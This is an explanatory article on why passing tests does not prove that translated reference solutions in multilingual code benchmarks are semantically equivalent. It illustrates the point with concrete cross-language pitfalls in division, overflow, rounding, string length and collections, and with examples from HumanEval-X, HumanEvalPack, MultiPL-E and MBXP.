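# Semantic equivalence in multilingual code-translation benchmarks: why passing tests is not enough, and how to check

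## What does a translated benchmark have to preserve?

A code benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems that researchers use to measure how well a language model writes programs. Many benchmarks began in one language, usually Python. To compare models across languages, or to test whether a model can translate code between languages, researchers rewrite every problem in an existing set in other languages, such as Java, C++ and Go. The scores are comparable only if the Java version of a problem is still the same problem as the Python version. In particular, the solutions supplied with the two versions should be semantically equivalent, meaning they give the same observable result on every valid input. Benchmarks check this by running programs on a small number of test inputs, so they can pass a program that behaves differently on other inputs. A badly built test can also fail a correct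 program.

### The parts of a problem

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems that several multilingual benchmarks have since borrowed. They wrote the problems by hand because their models had trained on a large part of GitHub, where solutions to published exercises are easy to find. In the dataset hosted on Hugging Face, each problem has five fields: an identifier, a prompt, a canonical solution, a test program and the name of the function under test.

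One of the easiest problems, `incr_list`, is to write a function that adds 1 to each element of a list. Codex, the OpenAI model for which Chen and colleagues built the benchmark, solved it in about nine tries out of ten. The problem has these parts:

| Part | Python original | What a new language needs |
|---|---|---|
| Function signature | `incr_list(l: list)` | A declaration in the new syntax, often with stricter types |
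| Description | One sentence and two worked examples, such as `[1, 2, 3]` giving `[2, 3, 4]` | The same sentence, with the examples in the new notation |
| Reference solution | One line that returns `i + 1` for each `i` in the list | A new program with the same behaviour |
| Tests | Assertions that pair an input with its expected output | The same inputs and outputs as values of the new language |
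| Test harness | A Python interpreter inside a sandbox | A compiler or interpreter, libraries, a time limit and a way to compare outputs |

The prompt consists of the signature and the description. The reference solution is the one the benchmark supplies as correct (papers also call it the canonical or gold solution). HumanEval has 7.7 tests per problem on average.

Translating a function's signature involves deciding which inputs to accept. Python's `list` doesn't specify the type of its elements, so the original function accepts a list of fractions as well as a list of integers. A Java signature that takes a list of integers excludes fractions, so whoever writes it has narrowed the problem, perhaps without noticing.

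Running and testing a program takes more steps in some languages than in others. Chen and colleagues needed a sandbox mainly for security, since a generated program might damage the machine that runs it. The survey *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that Rust and C++ also require compilation, linking and dependency management, each of which can fail for reasons unrelated to the program's meaning. Because of these extra steps, a problem can be harder to pass in its new language even when it has been translated faithfully.

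### Generation and translation

Researchers build two tasks on such problems. In generation, the model writes a program from a description in ordinary language. In translation, it rewrites a program from a source language in a target language. Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *CodeGeeX*, rewrote HumanEval by hand in four more languages to make HumanEval-X, which supports both tasks. For generation, the model gets the declaration and the description. For translation, it gets the declarations in both languages and the reference solution in the source language. Zheng and colleagues withhold the description in translation because a model that had it could ignore the source program and solve the problem afresh.

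An unfaithful reference solution does more harm in translation than in generation. Suppose the Java reference for `incr_list` returns null for an empty list, where the Python original returns an empty list. A model that generates Java from the description is not given this program, and its score depends on the tests. The flaw therefore affects the generation score only if the expected outputs came from running the flawed program.

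A model that translates from Java to Go receives the flawed program as input, and without a description it has little evidence that anything is wrong. If the Go tests come from the Python original and include the empty list, a faithful translation fails and an unfaithful one that happens to repair the flaw passes. If the tests leave out the empty list, both pass. The score doesn't measure how well the model preserved the source program's behavior in either case. HumanEval-X has five languages and therefore 20 translation directions, so a flaw in one reference solution affects the four directions in which it is the source program.

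### Equivalence and passing

Take a program $P$ in language $A$ and a program $Q$ in language $B$. The two cannot literally receive the same input, since a Python list and a Java list are different objects, so a definition of equivalence needs conversions at both ends. Let $e_A$ and $e_B$ write an abstract input $x$, such as the sequence 1, 2, 3, as a value of each language, and let $n_A$ and $n_B$ bring the outputs back into one common, normalised form. Let $D$ be the input domain, the set of inputs on which the solutions have to agree. Semantic equivalence is then the condition

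$$\forall x \in D:\quad n_A\big(P(e_A(x))\big) = n_B\big(Q(e_B(x))\big).$$

*QiMeng-MuPa* (2025), a paper on parallelizing sequential code, defines the goal of translation this way, with the source program's domain as $D$. In *Functionally Equivalent or Not?*, Kachroo, Hui and colleagues (2026) specify the conversions. They use fixed adapters to turn one logical call into each program's format, and they declare a comparison rule for each kind of output, such as a tolerance for floating-point numbers.

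Passing a benchmark is the same condition over a finite test set $T$ inside $D$:

$$\forall x \in T:\quad n_A\big(P(e_A(x))\big) = n_B\big(Q(e_B(x))\big), \qquad T \subset D.$$

Some researchers include the tests in the definition of the task. *CodePivot* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines a translation task as a source program, a finite set of tests and a pair of languages, and counts a translation as valid if it passes the same tests as the source program. A computer can check this condition, but it is weaker than requiring the two programs to behave the same on every input. Oddly, when the source program fails a test, a translation can give a different wrong answer on that test and still be valid.

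HumanEval's harness compares the output of $Q$ with an expected value written by the test's author, without running $P$. The source of the right answer for a test input is called the oracle. It can be a recorded value, as in HumanEval, or the original program running alongside the new one.

A false pass is a translation that satisfies the condition on $T$ and breaks it somewhere else in $D$. Any input on which it breaks is an exposing input. Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, work out how likely random tests are to miss one. If a randomly drawn input exposes the difference with probability $\delta$, then $m$ independent tests all miss it with probability

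$$(1-\delta)^m.$$

With eight tests, about the HumanEval average, a difference that affects 5% of inputs goes undetected about 66% of the time. With 500 tests, a difference that affects 1% of inputs goes undetected less than 1% of the time. Ravuri and Amarasinghe find this reassuring because, in their view, most real defects affect a sizeable part of the input space. Whether that holds depends heavily on how the tests are drawn. A mistake that shows only on the empty list, or at one boundary value, has a $\delta$ close to zero under most random distributions. Hand-written tests are not random draws, and a careful test writer who targets boundary values can catch such mistakes much more often than the formula predicts.

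Code that passes a benchmark's tests can still behave differently from the reference solution, though the evidence here comes from bug fixes within Python, not from translation. Kachroo and colleagues took 331 machine-written patches that had passed all the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, and looked for inputs on which each patch behaved differently from the benchmark's own patch. They found and ran such an input for 94 of them (28.4%). Some of these differences may not be defects, since a patch can do something extra and harmless, but the tests missed all of them.

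The opposite error is a false failure, where an equivalent translation fails the check. In the ideal check, every test input lies in $D$, so an equivalent program always satisfies the condition on $T$. A false failure therefore means that the actual check differs from the ideal one. A test input may lie outside $D$, the recorded answer may be wrong, the comparison may be stricter than the normalisation allows, a library may be missing, or the time limit may be too tight. Adding tests makes false passes rarer, but it doesn't fix false failures, and each new test can introduce another such mistake.

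No procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they are equivalent. Let $P$ be a program that always stops. For any program $R$, we can write a program $Q$ that runs $R$, discards its output, and then does what $P$ does. $Q$ is equivalent to $P$ only if $R$ stops, so a procedure for deciding equivalence would also decide whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

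In the general case, a single input on which two programs behave differently proves that they are not equivalent, but even a long search that finds no such input does not prove that they are. Kachroo and colleagues applied this when they audited a benchmark of program pairs labeled "equivalent" or "inequivalent". They overturned an "equivalent" label when they could run an input that exposed a difference, and they kept an "inequivalent" label when they could not find such an input, even if their own method classified the pair as equivalent.

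### From passing to a score

Researchers used to score code translations by how much text they shared with the reference solution, usually with BLEU, a measure developed for translating human languages. *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (2020), which introduced the TransCoder model, replaced this with computational accuracy, the share of translations whose outputs match the expected ones on all the test inputs. Only 3.1% of TransCoder's C++ to Java translations were identical to the reference, but 60.9% returned the expected outputs. Tests have gaps, but they are a large improvement on BLEU. *Beyond BLEU* (2026) found that BLEU's correlation with correct behaviour ranged from −0.13 to 0.35, which is weak at best.

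The term computational accuracy is not always used in the same way. Jiang and colleagues describe it as a measure at the level of single inputs and outputs, which would give partial credit to a translation that is right on nine inputs out of ten. Under the original all-or-nothing definition, that translation scores zero.

The other common score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled programs passes all the tests. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing $n$ samples for a problem, counting the $c$ samples that pass, and averaging over all problems the quantity

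$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

For pass@1 this reduces to $c/n$. If 50 of 200 samples pass, the problem contributes 0.25. When a model gives one translation per problem, pass@1 and computational accuracy are equal. Both count a false pass as a success and a false failure as an error. Pass@k is more susceptible to false passes at larger values of $k$, because one incorrect sample that passes the tests is enough to mark the problem as solved.

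### The choice of inputs and outputs

Whether two programs are equivalent depends on $D$ and on what the normalised output includes, and the problem descriptions often leave both open. The description of another HumanEval problem limits the input to non-empty lists of integers, so a disagreement on the empty list does not matter there. The description of `incr_list` sets no such limit. A Java version with ordinary 32-bit integers is equivalent to the Python one if $D$ stops at a million, but not if $D$ contains integers of any size, because the Java version wraps round to a negative number at the top of its range.

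Outputs also need careful comparison, because a function can do more than return a value. Suppose a translation of `incr_list` adds 1 to each element of the caller's own list and then returns that list. A test that checks only the return value will pass because that value is correct, but the caller's data has changed. Kachroo and colleagues list what a comparison can cover besides the return value: exceptions, changes to the arguments, effects on files or networks, stored state, and whether the program stops.

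Papers on program equivalence treat errors differently. *PEQcheck* (2021), on checking equivalence within programs, uses partial equivalence, which compares only runs that end normally, so it ignores an input on which one program crashes and the other returns a value. *Tamarin* (2018), on programs in the MIPS assembly language, counts such an input as a difference, and treats two programs that both crash as agreeing. Kachroo and colleagues by default also require the exception types to match. Applying that rule across languages requires a table of corresponding exceptions, since Python and Java use different names even for division by zero.

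Running time can count as well. In *Equivalence Is In The Eye Of The Beholder* (1997), Gurevich and Huggins set out several reasonable definitions of equivalence, ranging from equal outputs, to equal outputs with the same time complexity, to programs that no observer could tell apart. They declined to call any of them best for all purposes. Code benchmarks mostly check only for equal outputs, but if there is a time limit, a program with the right outputs still fails when it is too slow.

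Some problems have more than one correct output. Li and colleagues exclude programs that can give different outputs for the same input, and Ravuri and Amarasinghe set aside tasks that accept any ordering or any way of breaking ties. Normalisation can handle the simpler cases, for example by sorting both outputs when order does not matter. A task that accepts any valid answer needs a different kind of oracle, one that checks whether an answer is valid.

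Semantic equivalence also depends on the language pair. Jiang and colleagues call it "language-relative" and give the example of a C-to-Rust translation that removes undefined behaviour, meaning operations for which the C standard prescribes no result, such as reading past the end of an array. The Rust program is arguably better than the C program, but strictly it does not behave identically. One solution is to drop the inputs that trigger undefined behaviour from $D$. This works when the source is C but not when it is Java, where reading past the end of an array raises a definite exception that a translation might have to reproduce.

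A benchmark in many languages therefore cannot safely choose a different input domain $D$ for each pair of languages. If the Python and Java solutions agree on one set of inputs, and the Java and Go solutions agree on another, the Python and Go solutions are guaranteed to agree only on inputs in both sets. Kachroo and colleagues add that the specification has to be fixed independently of the comparison. Otherwise, someone could exclude an input after it exposes a difference between solutions.

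## How can two solutions pass the same tests and still differ?

Suppose a benchmark problem asks for the average of two integers, rounded down to a whole number. The Python reference solution returns `(a + b) // 2`, using Python's integer division operator, `//`. A translator declares `a` and `b` as 32-bit integers in Java and writes `(a + b) / 2`, since Java's `/` does integer division when both operands are integers. The two lines look almost the same and give the same results for the first three inputs below.

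| Input | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 3 | 3 |
| (3, 4) | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, 0) | −2 | −1 |
| (2147483647, 1) | 1073741824 | −1073741824 |

For the input (−3, 0), the exact average is −1.5. Python rounds it down to −2, while Java drops the fraction and returns −1. Rounding down and dropping the fraction give the same answer for positive sums, so the test (3, 4) can't distinguish the two programs, even though its average needs rounding.

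The results in the last row differ for another reason. A 32-bit integer in Java can't exceed 2147483647, and the sum here is one more than that. Java's sum wraps round to −2147483648, and half of that is −1073741824. Python's integers grow as needed, so its sum is correct.

The two programs always differ when the sum doesn't fit in 32 bits. When it does fit, they differ only if the sum is negative and odd. A hundred more tests with small positive numbers would therefore not expose the difference. Code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute, doesn't help either, because the function has one line and the first test already brings coverage to 100%.

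If the problem limits inputs to non-negative numbers below a billion, the two programs are equivalent. Limiting inputs to numbers that fit in a signed 32-bit integer is not enough, because 2147483647 and 1 both fit but their sum does not.

Repairing the program to handle one exposing input can make it worse on another. Java programmers often avoid this kind of overflow by writing `(a + b) >>> 1`, which treats the sum as an unsigned number and shifts its bits one place to the right. This gives the right answer on (2147483647, 1) and still passes the three original tests, but it returns 2147483646 on (−3, 0). Computing the sum as a 64-bit integer and dividing it by 2 with `Math.floorDiv`, which rounds down, works for all 32-bit inputs.

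### Numbers

The quotient $q$ and remainder $r$ of $a$ divided by $b$ satisfy $a = bq + r$ in all the languages here, so languages that compute different quotients also compute different remainders. Dividing −7 by 3 gives −3 remainder 2 in Python, and −2 remainder −1 in Java and C. As Rabbi, Saha and Yang (2026) explain in *Beyond Translation Accuracy*, a study of failed translations, Python's remainder takes the sign of the divisor, while Java's and C's takes the sign of the number being divided. For example, `n % 2 == 1`, a common test for odd numbers, is true for −3 in Python and false in Java. A Java translation that copies this test runs without an error but returns the wrong answer for −3. Some reference solutions in TransCoder's test set also contain integer-division mistakes.

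Overflow often produces an answer that looks reasonable. A factorial function with 32-bit integers is correct for inputs up to 12. The factorial of 13 is 6227020800, but Java returns 1932053504, which is positive and has the same number of digits. Every larger input also gives a wrong answer, and inputs of 34 or more give 0.

Languages also handle integer overflow differently. Go and Java wrap around, while C leaves signed overflow undefined. By default, Rust stops with an error in a debug build and wraps in a release build, so the behavior of a Rust reference solution can depend on the harness's compiler settings. JavaScript's ordinary numbers are floating-point and don't wrap, but they lose precision above a certain size. For example, adding 1 to 9007199254740992 returns the same number.

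The standard rounding functions in Python, C and Java each use a different rule for numbers halfway between two integers.

| Value | Python `round` | C `round` | Java `Math.round` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| −2.5 | −2 | −3 | −2 |
| −3.5 | −4 | −4 | −3 |

When a number is halfway between two integers, Python rounds to the even one, C rounds away from zero, and Java rounds up. Rabbi and colleagues put Java with C among the languages that typically round away from zero, which is true of Java for 2.5 but not for −2.5. No single test value can separate all three rules, because there are only two integers to round to. Testing 2.5 separates Python, which returns 2, from C and Java, which return 3. Testing −2.5 separates C, which returns −3, from Python and Java, which return −2. A test suite that contains only 3.5 would miss these differences because all three languages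 return 4.

### Text

The length of a string depends on which units the language counts. Python counts code points, the numbers Unicode assigns to characters. Java counts 16-bit units, and each code point takes one or two. Go and Rust count bytes, and each code point takes one to four in UTF-8, the usual encoding.

| String | Python `len(s)` | Java `s.length()` | Go `len(s)` | Rust `s.len()` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
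| `cat` | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| `é` (one code point) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| `😊` | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

All four languages give the same result for ASCII text (unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation). An accented letter is enough to expose a difference between Python and Go, but exposing one between Python and Java usually takes a rarer character, such as an emoji.

Ibrahimzada, Paulsen and colleagues (2025) found this mistake in a real translation from Go to Rust. Their system, *MatchFixAgent*, uses language models and generated tests to judge whether a translated function is equivalent to its source. The function here computes an edit distance, the number of characters to insert or delete to turn one string into another. It subtracts the length of the strings' longest common subsequence (the longest sequence of characters that appears in both strings in the same order, with gaps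 allowed) from the length of each string, then adds the two results.

The slides that Ibrahimzada and colleagues presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026 show the code and an exposing input. To turn `👍a` into `a`, it is enough to delete one character, and the Go function returns 1. The Rust function returns 4. The thumbs-up takes four bytes, so the two calculations are

$$\text{Go: } (2-1)+(1-1)=1, \qquad \text{Rust: } (5-1)+(1-1)=4.$$

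Go's `len` returns the number of bytes in a string and the number of elements in a slice, Go's resizable list. *builtin function* (2021) reproduces this description from Go, and Griesemer (2018), in *spec*, wrote the same definition of string length into the Go specification. The paper's explanation, that Go's `len` counts Unicode characters while Rust's `.len()` counts bytes, is therefore wrong for strings.

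The Go function counts characters because it calls `len([]rune(str1))`, which converts the string into a slice of runes, Go's name for code points, and counts the elements. The Rust translation dropped this conversion and calls `str1.len()`, which counts bytes. The correct Rust for this function is `str1.chars().count()`. Rust's `.len()` would have been the faithful translation if the Go function had called `len(str1)`, which also counts bytes. Anyone who took the paper's sentence as a general rule and replaced every Go `len` with `.chars().count()` would therefore break the programs that count bytes on purpose.

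An earlier tool, Oxidizer, had accepted the faulty pair. Zhang, David and colleagues (2025) built it to translate whole Go projects into Rust, as described in *Scalable, Validated Code Translation of Entire Projects Using Large Language Models*. Oxidizer compares a function's inputs and outputs before and after translation, and on average it validated 73% of the functions in a project. Ibrahimzada and colleagues explain that the inputs for the edit-distance function came from the project's unit tests, which contained only ASCII strings.

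The project is probably go-edlib, the only string-comparison library among the six Go projects in the study. pkg.go.dev's *Go-edlib* (2021) describes the library as fully compatible with Unicode and lists its test coverage as 100%. Strings with emoji are therefore valid input, and the difference is a real defect. Every test of the function would run the faulty Rust expression, so measuring coverage would not show that a test case is missing.

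Ibrahimzada and colleagues reviewed 145 cases in which MatchFixAgent and an existing validation method disagreed. The existing method was wrong in 88 of them, and inadequate unit tests caused 42 of those errors. Because the sample contains only disagreements, we can't use it to estimate how often such methods are wrong overall.

Solutions can also differ in how they convert text into numbers, and tests that use only plain numerals such as `"42"` won't reveal the differences. Python's `int` accepts surrounding spaces and underscores between digits, so it reads `" 42 "` as 42 and `"1_000"` as 1000, but it raises an error on `"42abc"`. Java's `Integer.parseInt` throws an exception on all three. JavaScript's `parseInt` reads as many digits as it can and ignores the rest, which gives 42, 1 and 42. Its result for `"1_000"` is the most worrying, since the program continues with a number a thousand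 times too small.

### Collections and objects

Python dictionaries keep their keys in insertion order. Java's `HashMap` doesn't guarantee any order, though in the usual implementation small integers come out in ascending order. A function that returns the most frequent element of a list might count the elements in a map and keep the first key with the highest count. On `[3, 1]`, where the elements tie, the Python version returns 3 and the Java version returns 1. The two versions agree when a list has a single most frequent element. The Go version is harder to test because Go deliberately varies the order of iteration over a map, so the same program can return 3 on one run and 1 on the next. A reference solution can therefore pass when the benchmark's makers check it and fail later.

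A Java translation of a Python function can match the original on small integers but not on larger ones because `==` works differently in the two languages. In Python, `==` compares the values of two integers, but in Java, `==` between two elements of a `List<Integer>` checks whether they are the same object in memory. Java keeps one shared object for each integer from −128 to 127 and by default normally creates new objects outside that range. A function that uses `==` to check whether the two elements of a list are equal therefore returns true for both `[127, 127]` and `[128, 128]` in Python, but returns false for `[128, 128]` in Java. People tend to write tests with small numbers because they are easy to check by eye, and those tests all pass. Using `.equals` instead of `==` in the Java version fixes the bug.

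Like the faulty `incr_list`, a translation that sorts a list can change its caller's data. To find a median, a Python function might call `sorted(xs)`, which makes a new list, while its Java translation calls `Collections.sort(xs)`, which reorders the caller's list. Both return 2 for `[3, 1, 2]`, but if the caller then reads the first element of its list, it gets 3 in Python and 1 in Java.

Taking part of a list has the same problem. If `xs` is `[3, 1, 2]`, the Python statement `ys = xs[0:2]` copies the first two elements, so setting `ys[0]` to 0 leaves `xs` unchanged. In Go, the equivalent slice shares storage with `xs`, so the same assignment changes `xs` to `[0, 1, 2]`. The difference matters only if the program changes the shorter list and later uses the longer one.

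### Missing values and errors

Looking up a missing key with `counts["x"]` raises an error in Python. In Go, the same expression on a map of integers returns 0, as if the key were present with a count of zero. Java's `counts.get("x")` returns null, and the program fails only if it uses the result as a number.

Ibrahimzada and colleagues found a translation with this defect that both Oxidizer and MatchFixAgent had accepted. The Go function looks up words in a map, treats any missing word as zero and continues, but the Rust version returns an error at the first missing word. Neither tool had tested a missing word. Two of the researchers noticed the mistake only when they reviewed a sample of 110 verdicts on which MatchFixAgent and an existing method agreed, four of which they judged to be wrong. Agreement between two validators is weaker evidence than it seems if their tests have the same gap.

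An operation that fails in one language can return an ordinary result in another. In Python, `xs[-1]` is the last element of a list, but in Java, `xs.get(-1)` throws an exception. If a loop that compares each element of `[5, 6, 7]` with the one before it mistakenly starts at position 0, the Python version compares 5 with 7, while a literal Java translation crashes. Floating-point division by zero, `1.0 / 0.0`, raises an error in Python but returns infinity in Java. Partial equivalence, which ignores runs that end in an error, would miss both differences.

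Some of these differences are not defects, because the inputs that expose them cannot occur in practice. In another Go-to-Rust pair, from a text-ranking library called textrank, MatchFixAgent constructed a map on which the Go function returned 0 and the Rust function returned 1. Ibrahimzada and colleagues judged the functions equivalent because the library's public functions never produce a map in that state. On the benchmarks from the three automated validation tools, seven of MatchFixAgent's 36 wrong verdicts came from such impossible inputs. The valid inputs for a function inside a larger program may not be documented anywhere.

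### How likely random tests are to miss a difference

If a share $\delta$ of inputs exposes a difference between two solutions, $m$ random tests all miss it with probability $(1-\delta)^m$. With $\delta = 0.01$, eight tests miss it about 92% of the time, and 600 tests miss it about 0.2% of the time. If each of HumanEval's 164 problems had a translation with a difference of this size, eight random tests per problem would miss about 151 of the differences, and 600 per problem would probably miss none or one. Reducing the probability of a miss to 5% takes roughly $3/\delta$ tests, or about 300 here.

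The averaging example shows how much $\delta$ can vary with the way the tests are drawn:

| Range of `a` and `b` (uniform draws) | $\delta$ | Chance that eight tests miss |
|---|---|---|
| All 32-bit integers | about 0.44 | about 1% |
| −1000 to 1000 | about 0.25 | about 10% |
| 0 to 1000 | 0 | 100% |

The first figure, $7/16$, is the sum of the two causes' contributions. The sum of two random 32-bit integers overflows a quarter of the time. In the other three quarters, half the sums are negative and half of those are odd, which adds $3/16$. In the second range nothing overflows, so only negative odd sums expose the difference. In the third range no inputs expose it, so running more tests from that range won't help.

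A random test generator can miss boundary cases even if it covers the whole range. Python's `abs(-2147483648)` returns 2147483648, but Java's `Math.abs` returns −2147483648 because the positive number doesn't fit in a 32-bit `int`. This is the only 32-bit integer on which the two functions disagree, so $\delta$ is about one in 4.3 billion. The chance that 600 uniform random tests include it is about one in seven million, and even a billion tests miss it about 79% of the time.

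Random inputs also rarely have the structure that a function is meant to detect. A random string of ten lowercase letters is a palindrome about once in 12 million draws, so a palindrome checker that always returns false would pass almost any test suite made of such strings. Similarly, random 32-bit integers rarely expose the defect in the two-element equality check, because two of them are almost never equal. Drawing from 0 to 100 produces many equal pairs, but they all fall in the range where Java uses one shared object for equal values, so the check still passes.

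Passing 600 random tests is evidence that two solutions differ on few of the inputs the generator produces. If at least 0.5% of those inputs exposed a difference, the chance of passing all 600 tests would be at most about 5%. But the generated inputs may be a poor sample of the input domain, so ways of strengthening tests usually include choosing inputs deliberately as well as adding more of them.

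## How are problems carried into other languages, and where is meaning lost?

Researchers carry a benchmark into a new language mainly by rewriting each problem by hand or by converting it with a program that follows fixed rules. Human translators usually write a new reference solution as well. Conversion programs usually handle only the signature, the description and the tests, because translating a whole function body is much harder. Some projects use language models to write the missing solutions or extra tests.

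### Rewriting by hand

For HumanEval-X, Zheng and colleagues rewrote the prompt, reference solution and tests of all 164 HumanEval problems in C++, Java, JavaScript and Go. With the Python originals, this makes 820 problem-solution pairs. If the translator copied the tests correctly, a new solution that passes them agrees with the Python one on the few inputs tested, but whether it agrees on other inputs depends on how carefully the translator worked.

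*OctoPack* (Muennighoff, Liu et al., 2023) introduced HumanEvalPack, which adds Rust and two further tasks, repairing a faulty function and explaining a correct one. Both tasks need a reference solution in every language. Muennighoff and colleagues considered automatic conversion error-prone and relied on people for every part. The dataset card on Hugging Face describes the translations as similar to HumanEval-X "but with additional cleaning", and links to a list of changes. They evidently found things to change in HumanEval-X, although cleaning can mean layout as well as behavior.

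Human translators also make choices that change a problem. The Rust descriptions in HumanEvalPack leave out the worked examples, so they average 231 characters, compared with 352 to 365 in the other five languages. Muennighoff and colleagues explain that Rust is already verbose and that its type annotations make examples less necessary. But examples sometimes show how to break a tie or which way to round, which type annotations can't specify. A model that generates Rust from these descriptions therefore has less information about the problem than one that generates Java.

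A new solution may also work differently from the original. One HumanEvalPack problem counts the numbers in a list that are greater than 10 and whose first and last digits are both odd. The C++ reference solution turns each number into text and checks whether the character codes of both digits are odd. This works because the code for `0` is 48 and the other digits follow in order, so a digit's code is odd exactly when the digit is. The signature is more likely to cause trouble. It accepts a vector of `int` values, usually 32 bits each, so the C++ function can't receive 10000000001, though the Python one can.

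### The charge against HumanEvalPack

The paper that introduced PolyHumanEval, another multilingual version of HumanEval, criticizes HumanEvalPack for not ensuring that its solutions are equivalent. This criticism alone doesn't show that any two solutions disagree.

For the repair task, one of Muennighoff's team planted a bug in each of the 984 solutions. Each buggy program still runs but fails at least one test, so the tests in every language can tell the correct solution from at least one wrong one. This check is much weaker than mutation analysis, which plants bugs first and then counts how many the tests catch. Here the researchers chose bugs that the tests would catch.

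Some of the bugs are also easy to catch. The first problem asks whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a threshold, and the planted bug removes the call to `abs` that makes each difference positive. With a positive threshold, the buggy function returns true for every list of two or more numbers, so any test that expects false for such a list exposes it. A translation that overflows only on large inputs would be far harder to notice.

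An appendix to *OctoPack* mentions that in a few problems the same type of bug affects a different part of the program depending on the language, because the solutions are not "perfectly parallel across languages". This doesn't mean that the solutions behave differently, since two programs can have different structures and still be equivalent, as the digit-counting solution shows.

The objection seems fair on the narrow point. The section of *OctoPack* on building the benchmark doesn't describe comparing the solutions across languages on further inputs, and without that comparison their equivalence rests on the translators and the original tests. The easiest reported fault to trace is a minor one, a stray quotation mark in the Python tests, which a contributor removed according to the file history of BigCode's *humanevalpack* dataset repository. It has no bearing on whether the solutions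 agree.

### Converting signatures and tests by rule

For *MultiPL-E*, Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2022) wrote 18 small compilers, one for each new language and about 200 lines long on average, to convert HumanEval and MBPP, a set of 974 short Python problems from Google. Each compiler converts the function's signature, the description, the tests and, where the language needs them, the types. It doesn't convert the function's body because the model under test has to write that.

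Take a HumanEval problem that asks for the largest negative and the smallest positive integer in a list, with `None` where there isn't one. For the input `[2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7]`, the test expects `(None, 1)`. To convert it to JavaScript, the compiler:

1. writes the function's signature in JavaScript syntax;
2. replaces Python terms in the description with their nearest JavaScript equivalents;
3. converts the input and the expected output value by value, working through nested structures;
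4. chooses a way to compare the result with the expected output.

Python's `==` compares two lists item by item, while JavaScript's `===` checks whether two arrays are the same object. If a compiler translated tests by simply replacing one operator with the other, the tests would fail every correct function that returns an array. Cassano and colleagues avoid this by importing a comparison function from a testing library.

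The third step loses some meaning. Python distinguishes tuples, written with round brackets, from lists, so `(None, 1) == [None, 1]` is false. JavaScript has no standard tuple type, so the compiler turns both into arrays. A Python program fails the test if it returns a list instead of a tuple, a mistake that isn't possible in JavaScript. Cassano and colleagues found that models sometimes scored higher in JavaScript than in Python. Looser tests could explain a little of that difference, but the results don't show how much.

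Translating problems into languages with static types, which fix the type of every value before the program runs, takes more work. Most HumanEval problems already have type annotations, and Cassano and colleagues added them to the rest. For MBPP, they inferred the types from the values in the tests. If a Python function may return either an integer or `None`, the Rust version must return an optional type, so an expected output of `1` becomes `Some(1)`. Five HumanEval problems use types such as `Any`, which allows any value. C++ and Rust have no ordinary equivalent, so the compilers reject these problems.

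The languages therefore have slightly different sets of problems. The *MultiPL-E HumanEval* documentation page for EvalScope, a toolkit for evaluating models, lists 161 problems for Ruby, 160 for Scala, 159 for Julia, 158 for Swift and 156 for Rust. A model that solves 100 of the 156 Rust problems scores 64.1%. On all 164 problems, it could score anywhere from 61.0% to 65.9%, depending on how many of the missing eight it would have solved. A difference of two or three points between languages could come entirely from which problems were left out.

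Some information disappears before the conversion starts. The original MBPP prompts include the tests, but Cassano and colleagues hide them so that a model can't write code to fit them. One problem asks for the smallest missing element in a sorted array, and its first test calls the function with the list `[0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6]` and the numbers 0 and 6. The description doesn't mention the two extra numbers, so without the tests, a model has to guess what they are for.

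MultiPL-E supplies no reference solutions in the new languages. Code generation doesn't need them, but translation needs a source program, so MultiPL-E can supply one for translating from Python to Go but not from Java to Go. A reference solution that passes its tests also proves that the problem is solvable in that language, even if it proves little about equivalence. Without one, a converted problem could be impossible to solve and go unnoticed.

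### Reference solutions from a model

MBXP, a converted version of MBPP, includes solutions in the new languages. In *Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models*, Athiwaratkun, Gouda and colleagues (2022) convert the prompts and tests by rule, much as MultiPL-E does. They then sample solutions from a 13-billion-parameter language model and keep those that pass the tests.

Their converter infers the types of a function's arguments from the test values. If one test passes 1 and another passes 2.5, it assigns the more general floating-point type. If every test uses whole numbers, it assigns an integer type, even if the Python function also works on fractions. The tests therefore determine the input domain as well as the expected outputs.

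An example in the paper shows how much the tests can leave open. The problem is to compute a binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose $k$ items from $n$. The Python function adds two smaller coefficients, which it computes by calling itself. The Java function uses a loop that multiplies a 32-bit integer by $n+1-i$ and then divides it by $i$, for each $i$ from 1 to $k$. The problem has three tests, and both functions pass them all:

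| Input ($n$, $k$) | Correct answer | Java result |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) | 10 | 10 |
| (4, 3) | 4 | 4 |
| (3, 2) | 3 | 3 |
| (30, 15) | 155117520 | −131213633 |

The last row isn't one of the tests. Its correct answer fits easily into 32 bits, but the final multiplication, $145422675 \times 16 = 2326762800$, overflows before the division reduces the result. For $n$ up to 29 and $k$ from 0 to $n$, the Java function is always right. Comparing the two programs directly on (30, 15) would also be awkward, because the Python function calls itself about 310 million times and would probably hit a time limit.

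Choosing solutions by whether they pass also makes mistakes more common on hard problems. Suppose that each sample is correct with probability $p$, and is wrong but passes the tests with probability $q$. If the researchers keep the first sample that passes, the probability that it is wrong is

$$\frac{q}{p+q}.$$

With $q = 0.02$, about 3% of the solutions kept this way are wrong on an easy problem with $p = 0.6$, and half are wrong on a hard problem with $p = 0.02$. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that a problem gets some solution, but it doesn't change the share that are wrong. Only better tests, which lower $q$, or a better model can reduce that share.

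Some problems never got a solution. A copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, gives these counts for version 1.2:

| Language | Problems | With a reference solution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 968 | 967 | 99.9% |
| JavaScript | 966 | 938 | 97.1% |
| C++ | 848 | 773 | 91.2% |
| Java | 966 | 874 | 90.5% |
| Kotlin | 966 | 796 | 82.4% |
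| Ruby | 966 | 784 | 81.2% |
| C# | 968 | 725 | 74.9% |

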